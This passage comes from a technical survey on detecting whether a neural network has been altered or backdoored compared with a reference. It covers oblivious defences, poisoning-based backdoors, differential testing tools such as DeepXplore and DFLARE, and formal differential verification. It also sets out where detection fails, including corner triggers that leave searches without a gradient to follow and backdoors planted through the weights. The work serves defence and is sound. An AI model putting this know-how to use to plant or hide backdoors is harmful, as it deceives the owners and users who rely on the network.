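*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids querying the network near the suspicious input, where an attacker could have corrupted every answer. Its method builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract whole numbers modulo $n$ but be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, one can pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and use it again to add the results. All three steps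 are right about 61% of the time, whatever $x$ and $y$ are. Taking the most common answer from 101 attempts, each with a new $u$, reduces the chance of error to about 1%.

The method works because addition has a structure that connects the answer for one input to the answers for random others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees, but classifying photographs isn't known to have such a structure. Their defence also doesn't tell an owner whether two networks differ, because it aims to produce essentially the same predictions whether or not the supplied network has a backdoor.

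Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common way of planting a backdoor cannot hide the rule that identifies its triggers. The attacker influences training only through the labels of the training examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that no efficient defender could learn.

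In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction. This does not contradict the 2022 theorems, which concern backdoors planted through the network's weights or the randomness of training. The result also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. An owner whose tests have found no triggered inputs has no such examples, and Kaneko's argument does not show how to find one.

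### Searching with both networks

Most alterations aren't the work of a cryptographer, and a search that uses both networks can find differences that FGSM on the reference network misses. Let $F_c(x)$ and $F'_c(x)$ be the probabilities that the two networks give to class $c$, the label they both give to the seed. A simple search changes the input to increase

$$F_c(x) - \lambda F'_c(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to put on lowering the second probability. The search keeps the first network confident in the original label while pushing the second away from it.

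The three-pixel toy classifier shows how this differs from FGSM. The reference score is $f(x) = 2x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3$, and the altered score is $f(x) - 0.1x_1$, so the two networks disagree when $f(x)$ lies between 0 and $0.1x_1$. Starting from an input labelled A, FGSM lowers the first pixel to reduce $f$, which also narrows this range. Raising the first pixel to 1 instead widens the range to its maximum of 0.1, and the other two pixels can be used to lower $f$ into it. Finding that the first pixel controls the width of the range requires information from the altered network.

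*DeepXplore* (2017) follows the gradient of this objective over many small steps, so it needs white-box access to every network it compares. It also tries to activate hidden units that no earlier test has activated, a goal called neuron coverage. It compared three networks at a time on handwritten digits, photographs, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps. For each network, it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that exposed a difference, starting from 2,000 seeds.

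These networks had different architectures or training settings, which made the task fairly easy. *DeepXplore* also reports results for pairs of nearly identical digit classifiers. The search took an average of 70 steps when the networks differed by one filter per layer, 454 when one had trained for five more passes through the data, and 616 when their training sets differed by 100 of the 60,000 images. When the training sets differed by a single image, the search found nothing in 1,000 steps. The search is therefore less reliable for the slight alterations that an owner would find hardest to notice in other ways.

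Other searches need only the networks' outputs. *DiffChaser* (2019) breeds a population of altered images, keeping those on which either network is close to a tie. This resembles looking for a small margin, and it doesn't measure the difference between the two networks. DAEGEN, which Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) describe in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, changes one randomly chosen pixel at a time and keeps the change if it increases

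$$|f_1(x') - f_2(x')| - c\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two networks' outputs. The second term penalises an image's distance from the seed $x$, and $c$ sets its weight.

Tian and colleagues' method, DFLARE, alters an image by adding noise, blurring it or changing pixels at random. It keeps an altered image if the gap between the two networks' top probabilities grows, or if the gap stays about the same but the outputs are unlike any seen before. It also learns which kinds of change tend to work and uses them more often.

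| Search | Information needed from both networks | Networks compared | Seeds that led to a disagreement | Average queries per disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepXplore* | Gradients | Trained separately | 39% to 100% | Not comparable |
| *DiffChaser* | Class probabilities | Original and compressed | 74% to 100% on small images, 12% to 21% on ImageNet | About 3,640 |
| DAEGEN | Top label and its probability | Trained separately | 99.2% on ImageNet | About 950 |
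| DFLARE | Class probabilities | Original and compressed | 100% | About 25 |

The *DiffChaser* figures come from Tian and colleagues, who ran it on the same 21 pairs of networks as DFLARE. They attribute its poor ImageNet results to an objective that ignores the difference between the networks. The DAEGEN figures come from other networks and a different type of comparison, so they don't show that DAEGEN is worse than DFLARE.

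Tian and colleagues also started DFLARE from every test image on which a pair of networks agreed, and it found a disagreement every time, for all 21 pairs. LeNet-5 and its 8-bit version disagreed on only one test image in 2,000, but starting from any of the others, the search found an input on which they disagreed, after an average of about 117 queries.

### What attacks on one network miss

Attacks on a single network work well for finding inputs on which two networks disagree if the two networks are very different. Matos Júnior and colleagues ran two black-box attacks on one ImageNet network and gave the resulting images to another with a different architecture. The second network gave a different label 73.1% of the time for one attack and 76.9% for the other, compared with 99.2% for DAEGEN. The attacks needed fewer queries than DAEGEN, about 560 and 420.

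Adversarial examples can fail badly at distinguishing a network from its compressed copy. In a preliminary test with three compressed MNIST networks, Tian and colleagues made adversarial examples with FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On average, only 18.6 of every 10,000 exposed a difference. Ordinary images did little worse, exposing a difference in 5 to 9 of every 10,000 cases for two 8-bit MNIST networks.

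A likely reason for the FGSM failures is that large steps carry an image across both networks' boundaries. This explains the Carlini-Wagner failures less well, because those examples normally end close to the boundary. The compression may have changed the scores so little that even these examples had too large a margin. Bisection would bring an FGSM image much closer to the boundary, so the result is stronger evidence against using unadjusted adversarial examples than against placing each probe just beside the boundary.

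Searching with both networks also has practical drawbacks. DAEGEN and DFLARE need probabilities from the compared network and must query it repeatedly during the search. FGSM probes need only its labels, and an owner can prepare them in advance and send the same set to many devices.

None of these searches would reliably find the corner trigger. The difference between the two networks is exactly zero until the four corners are almost white, so small changes to an ordinary image leave it at zero and can't guide the search. Neuron coverage could help by trying to activate the added unit, but the search would have to use the gradient of the unit's input, because the gradient of its output is zero while the unit is off.

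### Are the inputs realistic?

A search that can change any pixel may find images that no camera would produce. *DeepXplore* changes photographs only by making the whole image lighter or darker, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it only adds entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions, so the app keeps working. DFLARE uses noise and blur that can occur in practice, but it also replaces pixels at random. In one of its examples, a compressed network labelled a picture of a great white shark as a marimba.

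In *DiverGet*, Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) argue that a developer learns little from differences on heavily distorted or ambiguous inputs, because the original network would often be wrong on them too. Their method searches over combinations of natural distortions, and the strength of each, instead of individual pixels. On satellite and aerial images that record hundreds of wavelengths, its success rate was on average four times that of *DiffChaser*. Restricting a search to realistic changes therefore doesn't have to make it less effective.

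Like *PublicCheck*, *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a generative network's codes. It searches for varied images that make two networks' outputs differ, and discards any image that a separate network classifies as unrealistic or that is less than 40% similar to its nearest training image. On eight pairs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DiffGAN found four times as many differences as an earlier method, DRfuzz, in the same time, and more of its images were valid. It needs only the networks' outputs and doesn't depend on seed images.

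The pairs in that test differed in architecture, training data or training settings, and the aim was to help a developer choose between them, so the test isn't evidence that DiffGAN can find light tampering. Even the realistic images don't support the $3/n$ limit, because the search selects images that cause disagreements. Finding 1,000 of them doesn't show how often the networks disagree in use, and the networks may still disagree if the search finds none.

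### Proving that two networks agree

Formal equivalence checking uses a proof instead of sampling to compare two networks on every input in a region, such as all possible images or all images within a small distance of one photograph. The networks are exactly equivalent on a region if their scores are the same for every input in it, and approximately equivalent if no score differs by more than a chosen $\delta$. A third property requires only that the networks give each input in the region the same label.

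Exact equivalence is too strict for most compressed networks because rounding the weights changes the scores slightly. Approximate equivalence is more useful because, by the margin inequality, it guarantees that the labels match wherever the margin is above $2\delta$.

One can try to prove this by bounding each network's output separately and comparing the bounds, but the resulting bound on the difference is usually far too loose. In the toy example, the reference score $f$ lies between −3 and 2, and the altered score $g$ lies between −3 and 1.9. From these ranges alone, $f - g$ could be anywhere between −4.9 and 5. Subtracting the formulas first gives $f - g = 0.1x_1$, which lies between 0 and 0.1.

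Differential verification does this subtraction layer by layer. Let $h$ be the values entering a layer of the reference network, $W$ its weights and $b$ its biases, and mark the compared network's values with a prime. The difference between the two layers' weighted sums is

$$(W'h' + b') - (Wh + b) = W'(h' - h) + (W' - W)h + (b' - b).$$

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the difference that arises in the current layer. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, since its output never changes by more than its input. The verifier starts with identical inputs and applies these rules layer by layer until it reaches the scores.

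The bounds grow with depth because the verifier must allow for the worst case in every unit at once. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and compression changes each weight by at most 0.001. Each unit's weighted sum can then change by up to 0.1. If a unit in the next layer has 100 inputs that can each change by that much, and weights of size 0.1, those changes alone can shift its weighted sum by up to 1. In practice many of these changes would cancel out, but the bounds can't rely on that.

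A verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the region into smaller pieces and checking each one. This works best when the networks have few input variables. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce $2^{784}$ pieces, so verifiers choose their splits carefully and normally handle images by checking small regions around individual examples. Because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula, deciding whether two networks ever differ can be as hard as deciding whether a formula can ever be true, and no fast general method is known for that problem.

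Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced the layer-by-layer approach in *ReluDiff* (2020). They compared networks with copies whose weights they had shortened from 32 bits to 16. The networks included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, and digit classifiers with up to four hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 4 million weights. Their method proved more bounds than tools designed for a single network, and was much faster. A language model with 7 billion weights is more than a thousand times as large as the biggest classifier they tested.

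In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern, Janzen and Beckert (2024) aim for guarantees over larger regions. Their tool, VeryDiff, can check that the compared network gives the same label wherever the reference network's confidence is above a chosen level. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions, its median speedup over a leading general verifier was more than 300-fold. This guarantee complements FGSM probes because it excludes inputs on which the reference network is unsure, including those closest to its boundary.

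A proof that two networks are equivalent holds only for the range of inputs it covers. For an MNIST image with black corners, a verifier could prove that the network with the corner trigger matches the original exactly for all changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. Over all possible images, the same method would find that the score for the digit 3 might differ by 20, and the proof would fail. A proof can also fail for equivalent networks if the verifier's bounds are too loose. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, which real processors don't provide.

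### Comparing the weights

An owner with white-box access to both networks can compare their weights before running any of these tests. If all the weights match, the networks are the same. The comparison exposes even a backdoor that no efficient search over inputs could find, if the reference is clean. But if the company that trained the reference planted a backdoor in it, a perfect copy has the same backdoor.

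Two networks with different weights can still behave identically, as with the reordered hidden units described earlier. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rewritten as one that has an extra layer, is only a constant factor larger, and gives the same output for every input. But the rewritten network doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever loss is used. The original can still learn from such training, so the two networks differ even though they agree on every input.
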